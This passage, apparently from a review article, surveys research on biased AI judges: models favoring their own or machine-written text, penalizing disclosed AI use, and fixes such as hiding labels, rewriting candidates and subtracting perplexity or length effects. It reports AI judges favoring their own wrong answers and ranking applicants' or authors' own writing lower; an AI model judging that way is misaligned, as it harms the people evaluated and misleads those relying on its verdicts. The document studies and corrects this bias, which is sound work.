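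If the style boost f is 0.8 and the label penalty p is 0.5, hiding the label increases machine-written text's undeserved advantage from 0.3 to 0.8. If p is 2, the text has a disadvantage of 1.2 with the label and an advantage of 0.8 without it, so hiding the label reduces the error. Hiding the label increases the error whenever the penalty is less than twice the style boost, because the two biases had been partly canceling out.

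Hiding who wrote the text seems to help with literary passages. A smaller experiment in the same study took its machine-written passages only from GPT-4 and asked 556 people, as well as the models, to choose. People who saw no labels chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. The models chose it 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 49.4% of the time without labels. Hiding the labels made the models choose GPT-4's passage more often, but it also brought their rate much closer to that of people who saw no labels.

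The label could even lead models to favor a text that broke a plain rule. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 64% of the time when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often when it was labeled as human-written (18%) than when it was correctly labeled (39%), though only about 30 people judged it under each label.

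Product descriptions are probably the opposite case. Without labels, models chose GPT-4's descriptions 89% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. In the experiment with 14 models, correct labels divided the odds of choosing the machine's passage by about 1.8. If labels had the same effect here, the models would choose GPT-4's descriptions 82% of the time. Hiding the labels would then move the models 7 percentage points further from people's choices, but they would choose GPT-4's descriptions far more often than people do either way. This estimate is rough because nobody has tested these labels on these descriptions.

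Keeping machine labels to offset the style preference would still be a mistake, because the penalty applies to any text with the label, including text whose style gives it no advantage. The approach also relies on honest labels, yet writers who would lose by admitting they used AI could gain by lying about it. When the labels falsely presented the machine's passages as human and Queneau's as machine-written, the 14 models chose the machine's passages 65.7% of the time.

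Scientific conferences already face this problem, because many now require authors to state how they used AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and changed only this statement. Six AI reviewers then rated each version. Stating that AI had helped with the writing, code or research did not change the ratings significantly compared with stating that the authors had used no AI. All six reviewers gave lower ratings when told that AI had done everything, and three of them, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also did so when told that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments.

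In a simulation where one AI reviewer decided which papers to accept, the significant penalties for using an AI agent led it to reject some papers it had otherwise accepted. The share rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than a second review would have produced anyway. A conference could avoid this by removing the statement about AI use from the copy that the AI reviewer reads and keeping it in the published paper. Authors would then have less reason to hide their use of AI, but the reviewer would lose information that some editors may consider relevant.

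### What the judge can still tell from the text

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) hid authorship in debates where several models exchange answers and revise them. They removed the markers that told each model which answers were its own, so that it would weigh all the answers equally. Before this change, the models were far more likely to defer to the others than to cling to their own answers, so hiding authorship can also keep a model from abandoning its own answer too easily. But the method assumes that a model can't recognize its own answer without the marker, and a distinctive argument or phrasing could reveal it.

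The blog post results in the study by Saraf and colleagues suggest that such clues can matter. Without labels, Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time, while the other two judges chose Gemini's posts 7–12% of the time. Guessing among three posts would have produced about 33%, so guessing alone doesn't explain Gemini's figure. Gemini may have recognized its posts, found them more predictable or agreed with their view of the topic. Hiding the names doesn't affect any of these possible causes.

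Chae and colleagues, by contrast, found that self-preference averaged about zero without labels once they excluded the two undiscriminating judges. They take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But the selections all drew on the same 200 sentences, so they had little of the familiarity that comes from wording. The result fits the idea that self-preference in ordinary text depends on clues in the prose, but it can't show whether those clues work through recognition or predictability.

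Hiding labels does not stop models from favoring a style that most of them share. Sun and colleagues varied the true author and the label of health answers separately. Averaged across both labels, every model rated GPT-4o's answers above those by health professionals, but every model also rated answers lower when they were labeled as AI-written. The 40 people in the study showed both tendencies too, so GPT-4o's answers, unlike GPT-4's product descriptions, may have been better.

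## Does rewriting the candidates help?

Rewriting changes the wording a judge responds to, which hiding a label leaves intact. Researchers have tried four kinds of rewriting. They differ in which text changes and who changes it.

| Operation | Text that changes | Who changes it | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a few words | The judge's own answer | A third model | Reading questions |
| Full rewrite by a third model | The judge's own answer | A third model | Programs |
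| Full rewrite by the judge | The competing answer | The judge | Reading questions |
| One common style | Both answers | A third model | Everyday instructions |

Language models wrote all the candidates in these four experiments. The evidence about human text is less direct.

### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng used 2,086 multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, whose passages average about 4,200 words. Five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) each picked one of four options and gave a short reason. Each model then compared its own answer with another model's, once in each order. They kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and the judge chose the same answer both times.

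DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer over another model's in 73% of its pairs, but its answer was correct in only 66%. All three larger models judged noticeably less accurately when their own answer was the wrong one. The two small models instead often rejected their own correct answers.

In a separate conversation, Mahbub and Feng asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. When the judge's own answer was wrong, claiming that answer correlated with choosing it at 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.65). The link is fairly strong, but it could also arise because judges claim whichever answer they consider better.

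Changing the text is a stronger test. Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, replaced two words in the judge's own reason with synonyms and left the competing answer alone. All five judges then recognized their answers less often overall and chose their own wrong answers less often. Four additional judges showed the same pattern:

| Judge | Chose its own wrong answer: before | After | Recognized its own answer: before | After |
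|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Replacing two words with synonyms reduced harmful self-preference by 3 to 7 percentage points, which is a lot for such a small edit. But recognition doesn't easily explain Mistral Small's results. It identified its own answer only 8% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, so it nearly always attributed its answer to the other model. Yet it usually chose its own wrong answers, and the synonyms reduced this tendency more than they did for any other judge in the table.

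A loss of quality from the synonyms is unlikely to explain much of the effect. Mahbub and Feng found that the same edits changed a judge's preferences significantly more when the judge had written the edited answer than when other models had written both answers. Thirty human annotators also compared 500 answers before and after the edit, with five annotators per pair, and found no difference in quality.

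These checks don't show whether the judges lost a clue to authorship or just found the text less predictable. Mahbub and Feng took the idea from methods for detecting machine-written text, which measure how strongly small edits affect a text's perplexity. Replacing a word the judge would have chosen with one it wouldn't makes the text harder to recognize and raises its perplexity for that judge.

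In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) replaced about a fifth of the words in machine-written and human-written documents with synonyms. On the scale of Binoculars, a detector of machine text, the machine-written documents moved more than twice as far toward the human end as the human-written ones. Shill and Nandi explain that machine text consists of high-probability words, so replacing them with less likely words reduces its predictability the most. The two-word edit may therefore work partly as a crude correction for the predictability of machine text.

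The edit can also make a judge reject its own correct answers. Over all pairs with one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by as much as 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's own answer was correct in about two-thirds of its pairs. Its accuracy rose on the other pairs, so it must have fallen by at least 4 points on those two-thirds.

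It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reduced favoritism. When Roytburg and colleagues applied the substitute-answer control to the same reading questions, less than a fifth of Llama 4 Scout's apparent self-preference remained, and none remained for Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B. They report no results for answers with synonyms.

### When the judge rewrites the competing answer

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the competing answer in the judge's style and left the judge's own answer unchanged. Harmful self-preference and recognition both increased. They attribute this to shared belief, since after the paraphrase the judge can distinguish the answers only by what they claim.

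The judge's agreement with its own answer explains why a preference remains after the paraphrase, but not why it grew, because the judge already agreed with that answer before. Something in the competitor's original wording must have been helping the competitor. Suppose agreement adds 1 point to the judge's answer and clearer writing adds 0.4 to the competitor's, so the judge's answer leads by 0.6. If the paraphrase makes the competitor's writing less clear and removes the 0.4, the lead grows to 1, even though the judge's beliefs haven't changed.

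The paraphrase might also have damaged the competitor's argument. In these pairs, the judge restated a correct answer that it had not chosen, and it could easily have dropped the story detail that made the answer convincing. Human annotators checked the synonyms, but Mahbub and Feng describe no similar check of the paraphrases.

To compare the effects of belief and style, Mahbub and Feng also switched who argued for each option. The judge wrote a reason for the competitor's correct option, and the competitor wrote one for the judge's wrong option. The three larger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, which now came with their own reason, while the two smaller judges became more likely to stay with their wrong option. Mahbub and Feng infer that the larger models favor their own writing even when it contradicts their original choice.

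Both results could also mean that judges follow the better argument. A strong model defending the correct option can probably find good evidence in the passage, while a weaker competitor will struggle to defend a wrong one. For a small judge, the competitor is usually the better writer, so it may argue more persuasively for the wrong option than the judge does for the correct one. Third-party judges could help separate these explanations, because they would respond to a better argument but have no writing of their own to favor.

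### Restyling a program

Code allows a more thorough rewrite, because researchers can run a program to check that it still does the same thing. Mahbub and Feng took programming problems that the judge, Llama 3.1 70B or Llama 3.3 70B, had got wrong and another model had solved. Qwen3-Coder-480B rewrote only the judge's faulty program, for example by turning step-by-step instructions into more declarative code. The comments stayed the same, and the researchers discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output differed from the original's on the test cases.

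Llama 3.1 70B became more accurate against three of the six competing models and stayed the same against the other three. Llama 3.3 70B improved more:

| Competing model | Correct verdicts: before | After | Recognized its own program: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.3% | 35.7% | 35.7% | 30.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7% | 54.6% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 50.0% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
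| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 13.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% |

If the judge improved because it no longer recognized its program, accuracy should have risen most where recognition fell most. Instead, accuracy more than doubled against GPT-3.5 Turbo while recognition hardly changed, and recognition fell most against Phi-3.5 Mini, where accuracy didn't change. But the samples are small, so an increase from 66.7% to 83.3% could be a single extra correct verdict out of six.

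Restyling may also have made the mistakes easier to see. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose by about 16 points on average across the six competitors. On the same set of programming problems, Roytburg and colleagues found that this judge favored its own wrong programs over the substitutes' by only 9 points. The two figures come from different calculations, but the gap between them suggests that restyling did more than reduce favoritism. Third-party judges could assess the restyled programs to show whether the mistakes had become more obvious.

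### A paraphrase can leave signs of the author

The predictions for rewriting depended on the assumption that a judge no longer recognizes its own text once another model has rewritten it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, give reason to doubt this. They trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written a text. The classifier was right about 97% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

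They then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the texts and retrained the classifier on the new versions. The classifier still identified which model wrote the original 91.4% of the time after paraphrasing and 91.8% after translation into Chinese. Accuracy fell to 58.1% when GPT-4o mini summarized each text in one paragraph. Much of the difference between the models therefore seems to be in what they include and how much detail they give, which a faithful paraphrase preserves.

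A judge hasn't been trained on thousands of labeled examples to spot these signs, so it may not notice or use them. Still, having a third model paraphrase the candidates doesn't guarantee anonymity. Summarizing hides more, but it also discards more of what the judge is supposed to assess.

### Putting every answer into one style

*Beyond the Surface* describes an experiment in which a third model rewrote both candidates. To measure self-preference, the researchers compared a judge's verdicts with "gold judgments" from three other models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their DBG score is the share of pairs a model wins by its own verdict minus the share it wins by the gold judgments. In theory, this is

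$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

Here δ is the difference in quality between the two answers, b is the judge's bias toward its own answer, and σ is the S-shaped curve that turns a difference into a probability. The score is zero if the judge has no bias.

By the gold judgments, Qwen2.5-72B deserved to win 54.5% of its pairs against Llama 3.1 70B. It gave itself the win in 52.3%, so its DBG score was −2.2 points. Without the gold judgments, Qwen would have seemed to favor itself slightly, because Llama gave it the win in only 50.0%. The gold judgments are imperfect, and in a check on 100 pairs they matched human choices 74% of the time. The two still gave the stronger model similar shares of wins (66% and 63%).

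For the test of style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers to everyday instructions in an "attractive" or a "humorous" style. The researchers removed it from the gold judges for this test. They report these DBG scores:

| Judge | Competing model | Common style | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
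| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |

The two Llama models were base versions, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. All four scores fell but none reached zero, which the researchers take as a sign that content also contributes to self-preference.

The DBG score could also fall without the judge becoming fairer. A judge that picks at random will choose its own answers half the time. If its answers are better in 31.3% of pairs, its score is 50 − 31.3 = 18.7. If the rewrite brings the two models' answers closer in quality, so that the judge's answers are better in 42.8% of pairs, the score drops to 7.2 even though the judge still picks at random.

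Small judges may get high scores by guessing. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7, but when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same kind of comparison, it chose its own losing answers and the substitutes' equally often, about half the time. Its high score therefore seems to reflect guessing. The larger models are less likely to guess, but their scores were already low, so the rewrite changed them by less than 2 points.

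To check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, the researchers also plotted numerical representations of the answers before and after rewriting. The two sets of points largely overlapped, which suggests that the answers still covered the same subjects. However, a changed fact or a missing caveat could easily go unnoticed in such a plot.

A much simpler way to give the candidates a common style is to strip their formatting, which a short program can do without changing any words. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five model judges strongly preferred text with markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) to plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose the markdown version 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Someone who writes in ordinary paragraphs could therefore lose to a chatbot because of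 formatting alone.

### What happens to human text

If a judge prefers machine-written text in general, rewriting only the machine's text does little, because it replaces one model's style with another's. Rewriting the human text should help more, by making it more like the machine's.

Shill and Nandi's results partly support this. They paraphrased human and machine documents with DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, and ran detectors set to flag 1% of the original human documents. After paraphrasing, the detector Binoculars flagged 14% of the human documents, and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. Binoculars still caught 68% of the machine documents, compared with 74% before. Shill and Nandi conclude that the paraphraser adds its own signature instead of simply removing the original model's.

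But paraphrasing doesn't always make human text look more machine-written. Two older detectors, which rely on how probable each word is, flagged almost none of the paraphrased human documents. In a separate test with five paraphrases of each document, Fast-DetectGPT's scores moved toward the human end for both kinds of text, and the average gap between human and machine text shrank by about three-quarters, from 4.80 to 1.18. Paraphrasing both texts seems to make them more alike, but whether the result looks human or machine-written depends on the paraphraser and the detector. It remains to be shown that a judge's preference would shrink by a similar amount.

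The résumé experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closer to a test with judges. The models wrote new summaries instead of rewriting the applicants' own, but the results still show how a judge's preference changes when a machine-written summary replaces the human one. The larger models favored their own summaries over human ones by more than 65 points, even after the researchers controlled for quality. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did not consistently favor their own summaries over other models'. DeepSeek-V3 did, by 28 points over GPT-4o's and 69 over Llama's before any control for quality. Using another model could therefore reduce an applicant's disadvantage, but how much depends on which models the applicant and the employer use.

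Applicants have a good reason to let a model write for them. In Xu and colleagues' simulations of hiring in 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own summaries. If everyone responds by using a chatbot, the unfairness shrinks, but fewer people describe themselves in their own words.

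Rewriting human text by machine does not reliably raise its score, however. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared 504 papers from the ICLR 2026 conference with machine rewrites in a more confident and a less confident tone. All six AI reviewers scored the less confident rewrites below the originals. The confident rewrites scored higher than the originals with GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and about the same with the other two reviewers. Tone can evidently outweigh any benefit from machine wording. Some of the originals may already have contained machine-written passages, which would hide part of that benefit.

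The instructions given to the rewriting model also matter. *Review Arcade* (2026) found that superficial automated rewriting raised the overall score from AI reviewers for 36% of papers, but a default editing prompt had no significant effect. Authors who write to suit AI reviewers' preferences may therefore gain an advantage over those who only tidy their prose. A conference could reduce that advantage by rewriting every submission in the same way, if its rewrite removed the changes that had raised the score.

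### Making machine text more human instead

Rewriting could also make the candidates more alike by moving the machine's text toward human writing, instead of the reverse. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that, under certain conditions, repeated paraphrasing guided by samples of human writing can move machine text toward the human distribution. The paper also derives how quickly this happens and how requirements to preserve meaning and quality affect the speed.

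Rewriting often removes only part of the difference between machine-written and human text. *Small Is Enough* (2026) tested small add-ons to a language model that rewrite AI-edited text in a particular person's style. Several models rated how machine-like the paragraphs seemed, from 0 to 10. Human paragraphs averaged 3.47, AI-edited ones 6.85 and restyled ones 5.34, so the restyling removed a little under half of the difference. The ratings are rough, because one rater, a Mistral model, scored the human paragraphs as more machine-like than text that a model had written from scratch.

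Short messages may be easier to disguise. *PersonaFactory* (2026) gave four models 34 real chat messages and 34 machine rewrites in the style of invented personas. The models labeled 83–89% of the rewrites as human, and their overall accuracy was 50–57%, close to chance. But a model that can't identify which message is machine-written might still prefer one of them, so this result doesn't show that such rewrites would remove a judge's bias.

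Rewriting machine text to read more like human writing would at least leave the person's own text unchanged. But someone would have to choose which human style to imitate, and a company that wanted the judge to prefer its text would have no reason to do the rewriting voluntarily. The organization running the judge would therefore have to do it, and would first need to know which texts were machine-written.

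### Changes in meaning and quality

Rewriting the candidates is useful only if it preserves what the judge is supposed to assess. Models often fail to do this. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had models revise essays that people wrote in 2021, and the revisions changed the meaning significantly even when the prompt asked only for grammar edits. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) gives an example of a model that added new information to a peer review it had been asked only to polish.

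A rewrite can affect the outcome by changing what a text says. If it turns "helped with a product launch" into "led a product launch", the applicant looks more experienced. The comparison may then be fairer on style but less accurate about the person. A rewrite can also change the impression a text gives of its author. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), GPT-3.5's rewrites made trained classifiers more likely to predict that an author was older and had stronger moral concerns.

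Sometimes a machine rewrite is better than the original. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters tended to prefer machine-improved scientific texts for clarity and excitement, although they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases. They disagreed about which versions seemed more trustworthy and authentic. A third model that rewrites both candidates may therefore improve an unclear text more than a clear one, and the clear text would then lose an advantage that didn't come from bias.

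A small calculation shows when that cost is acceptable. Suppose the human text is better by q, while the machine text gets an undeserved boost of f from its style. After both texts have been through the same rewrite, a share a of the quality difference remains and a share c of the style boost remains. The human text now leads by

$$aq - cf$$

Suppose the human text's advantage in quality, q, is 1 and the machine text's style boost, f, is 1.5, so the machine text wrongly wins by 0.5 before the rewrite. If the rewrite keeps 60% of the quality difference and 25% of the style boost, the human text correctly wins by 0.225. If it keeps the same share of the style boost but only 30% of the quality difference, the machine text still wins, by 0.075. If the rewrite shrinks both by the same proportion, the machine text also still wins, but by a smaller margin that random error can more easily reverse.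 Rewriting both texts in a common style therefore helps only if it removes a larger share of the style boost than of the quality difference.

This is most plausible when the content can be separated from the prose, as with a list of qualifications or an answer to a factual question. It is least plausible for stories and personal essays, where the writing is a large part of what the judge should assess. The same is true when a developer compares chatbots partly on how well they write.

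### Which text to rewrite, and who should do it

The judge is a poor choice of rewriter. Mahbub and Feng's paraphrase test increased self-preference, although it changed only the competing answer. If the judge rewrote both answers, their styles would be more similar, but it could still restate one more faithfully because it considered that answer correct. A third model that wrote neither answer should be less likely to favor one, though it may make factual errors of its own.

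Rewriting only the judge's own text may be enough when a developer is comparing models with one another and is worried about the own-model premium. When the other candidate is human-written, the third model should rewrite both, which treats the two texts alike and doesn't require anyone to know which is which. An employer should also keep the originals, so that it can run the judge on both versions and send the pair to a person whenever the verdict changes. Some verdicts will change by chance, so the employer would also need to measure how often the verdict changes when the judge is run again on the same unedited pair.

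No published experiment seems to have put a human text and a machine text through the same rewrite and then measured which one the judge chose. The product listings that Laurito and colleagues collected would suit this test, since each product has a human description and a GPT-4 description based on the same facts, and models favored GPT-4's version far more than people did. Researchers could have a third model rewrite only the human listing, only GPT-4's listing, or both, and then ask models and people to choose again.

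Models chose GPT-4's original listings 89% of the time. If a shared preference for machine style explains this, the figure should fall toward 50% when the third model rewrites both listings, and most of the fall should appear when it rewrites only the human one. If the figure stays near 89%, the models must be responding to something that paraphrasing doesn't change, such as which features the listing mentions and in what order. Rewriting could also remove whatever people liked about the human listing. If it did, they would no longer prefer that listing when choosing between the rewritten versions.

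## Can a liking for predictable text be measured and subtracted?

A statistical correction leaves the candidates as they are and adjusts the judge's scores afterwards, so it avoids the changes of meaning that rewriting can cause. Its general form is

$$S_{\text{corrected}} = S_{\text{raw}} - \hat{c}\,x$$

Here x is the feature that sways the judge, such as perplexity or length, and ĉ is the estimated change in score per unit of x.

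Suppose a judge gives a machine-written product description 8.0 and a human-written one 7.5. Their perplexities are 10 and 20, and the estimated coefficient is −0.08, so each extra point of perplexity lowers a text's score by 0.08. The corrected scores are 8.0 + 0.8 = 8.8 for the machine-written description and 7.5 + 1.6 = 9.1 for the human-written one, which now ranks higher. With a coefficient of −0.04, the scores would be 8.4 and 8.3, and the machine-written description would still rank higher. The method therefore depends on a good estimate of the coefficient.

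### Search systems that favor machine-written documents

The cleanest tests of this idea come from search engines. A neural retriever turns a query and each document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and ranks the documents by how well their embeddings match the query's. It doesn't write text, so it has no prose of its own to recognize. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless found that such retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, which it called source bias.

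Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result. One of their collections paired human-written scientific abstracts with rewrites by Llama 2. The retriever TAS-B ranked a relevant rewrite first for 31.7% of queries and a relevant original first for 20.0%. Older search methods that match words are less consistent, and *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that their preferences vary.

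Dai and colleagues suggested that machine-written text has a more focused meaning with less noise, which makes it easier to match to a query. They proposed changing how retrievers are trained. A later group that included Dai gave a more specific explanation, along with a correction that needs no retraining.

### Estimating the effect of perplexity

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, argue that retrievers treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). At lower temperatures the rewrites were more predictable, and the retriever ANCE gave them higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections. Since the same model wrote all the rewrites, a preference for machine authorship can't explain this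 pattern. However, the correlation uses averages for each temperature, which leave out most of the variation between individual documents.

A correction needs a coefficient, which is hard to estimate because a document's subject affects both its perplexity and its relevance. Casual conversation, for instance, is easier to predict than a research paper. Wang and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes perplexity but has no other effect on the score. Their instrument was whether Llama had rewritten the document. They first predicted perplexity from this fact alone, and then predicted the retriever's score from the predicted perplexity. With only two sources of text, the result is a simple ratio:

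$$\hat{c} = \frac{\text{mean machine score} - \text{mean human score}}{\text{mean machine perplexity} - \text{mean human perplexity}}$$

If the machine versions average a score of 0.80 and a perplexity of 11, and the human versions average 0.72 and 15, the coefficient is 0.08 / −4 = −0.02. Wang and colleagues tested six retrievers on three collections and found a negative coefficient in 16 of the 18 cases, and 10 of these were statistically significant.

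The ratio also shows the method's main weakness, which is that it attributes anything that raises the scores of machine text to perplexity. In the example, both corrected averages are 1.02 (0.80 + 0.22 and 0.72 + 0.30). The correction closes the average gap on the texts used to estimate it whatever caused the gap, even if the rewrites were just clearer. Applying the correction to new texts is a better test of the method.

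Wang and colleagues also explain the effect theoretically. Retrievers usually start as language models trained to fill in hidden words. Under several simplifying assumptions, they prove that this task and matching documents to queries push a document's embedding in related directions. A retriever that models language better should then rank documents more accurately but also be more sensitive to perplexity.

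### What the correction gains and costs

Wang and colleagues estimated each retriever's coefficient from 128 training examples of general web searches, then applied it to three collections. A search engine can calculate every document's perplexity in advance, so the correction adds little work at search time.

The table shows the bias before and after the correction. The bias is the retriever's accuracy score for finding the relevant human documents minus its score for finding the machine versions, divided by the average of the two scores. It ranges from −200% to 200%, and negative values mean that the retriever favors machine text.

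| Retriever | Web searches | Covid research | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −23.7 → 5.9 | −39.6 → −18.4 | −2.9 → 29.2 |
| RoBERTa | −36.3 → 4.5 | −48.1 → −10.5 | −30.9 → 32.1 |
| ANCE | −21.0 → 35.0 | −33.6 → −1.9 | −1.6 → 26.3 |
| TAS-B | −49.2 → −10.0 | −73.4 → −37.4 | −1.9 → 23.5 |
| Contriever | −21.9 → −5.3 | −62.3 → −31.3 | −7.0 → 1.6 |
| coCondenser | −19.0 → 9.6 | −68.0 → −45.4 | −6.0 → 1.1 |

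The correction shifted preferences toward human text in all 18 cases, but often by too much or too little. In five cases, the retriever ended up favoring human documents more strongly than it had favored machine ones. Four of those five involved scientific papers, on which three of the four retrievers had shown almost no bias before the correction. On covid research, most retrievers kept a large part of their bias.

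Ranking accuracy fell in 14 of the 18 cases, usually by less than 2 points on a 100-point scale. BERT had the largest drop, from 53.7 to 45.9 on covid research. A coefficient can evidently be roughly right for one kind of text and far too large or too small for another.

### Is perplexity really the cause?

Two papers from 2026 dispute the explanation. Xion and Nejdl point out that the retrievers in the original experiments had all been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. Contriever favored human abstracts by 19.9% on the measure used above before this training, but favored the machine versions by 25.5% afterwards.

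This training had a less uniform effect in their other results. It moved five of eight combinations of model and collection toward machine text and three away from it, though seven of the eight favored machine text afterward. The training also made several models much worse at finding relevant passages, so their preferences may not be typical of a working search engine.

Xion and Nejdl then tested perplexity directly. They attached a word-predicting component to each retriever to measure how predictable a passage was to that retriever itself. If predictability drives the ranking, the more predictable version of a passage should usually get the higher score. It did so about half the time, and for Contriever on the scientific abstracts only 42.2% of the time. This counts against the perplexity explanation, but the component came from the original BERT model. If it fitted the retrained retrievers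 badly, its perplexity values would be noisy, and noise alone pushes agreement toward 50%.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) confirmed the role of training in a larger study, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. Three retrievers favored machine text in 16 of 42 tests before MS MARCO training and in 38 of 42 after it. The training data seems to be the reason. Passages that people had marked as relevant were more predictable than the rest of the collection, and the gap was almost as large as the one between machine rewrites and human originals. A retriever trained to recognize relevant passages therefore also learns to favor predictable text.

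However, perplexity accounts for only about a tenth of one percent of the variation in these retrievers' scores. Over 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, Huang and colleagues found correlations of just −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and score. This is compatible with the strong correlation in the temperature experiment, because averaging over many documents can make a weak tendency look very regular.

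Huang and colleagues also compared the perplexity correction with one that doesn't require knowing which property causes the bias. They averaged the difference between the embeddings of machine rewrites and their human originals, then removed that component from every passage's embedding. On average, 51.2% of the bias remained after this correction and 64.5% after the perplexity correction. Perplexity seems to be a proxy for several related properties, so subtracting it removes only some of the bias.

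A judge model could have learned a similar shortcut from the human ratings used to train chatbots, but these experiments involve only retrievers.

### Length and style in chatbot rankings

Public rankings of chatbots already subtract the effects of length and formatting, though not of perplexity. In AlpacaEval, a model judges other models' answers against those of a baseline model, and it tends to prefer long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, and then setting that difference to zero (described in *RainbowPO*, 2024). The correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, which are based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena's rankings did not yet correct for length, so the judge had probably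 liked long answers even more than people do.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which LMSYS (2024) published that August, applied the idea to the human votes. Their model can be written as

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z)$$

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as before, the β terms are the strengths of the two models, z lists the differences in style between their answers, and γ holds a coefficient for each difference. The features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Li and colleagues divide each difference in length by the combined length, because 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one.

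With style taken into account, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had the largest effect, and *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) found the same for Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by a model. The Arena ranking has controlled for style by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

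The coefficients need regular updating. *RSI Arena* estimated the effect of length at 0.17 in one round of votes and 0.39 in the next, while Chatbot Arena published an estimate of 0.25 in 2024. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that length control works only if every model has written both short and long answers, which AlpacaEval doesn't check. If one model always writes long answers, the regression can't separate the judge's preference for that model from its preference for long answers.

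Li and colleagues acknowledge that length can be a sign of quality. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer and may also be more accurate. If the regression has no separate measure of quality, it will subtract part of that accuracy as if it were style.

### Subtracting the bonus for a judge's own model

Spiliopoulou and colleagues include such a measure, since their regression compares a judge's scores with human ratings of the same answers. In full, the score that judge j gives to an answer by model m is

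$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j[m = j] + \lambda_{F(j)}[m \text{ in } j\text{'s family}] + \eta_d + \epsilon$$

S is the human rating, and β_j measures how closely the judge follows it. δ_j accounts for how strict or lenient the judge is in general, and η_d accounts for differences between criteria such as completeness and conciseness. γ_j is the bonus for the judge's own answers, and λ is the bonus for answers by other models of the same family. As in Żatuchin's model, a bracket equals 1 only if its condition holds.

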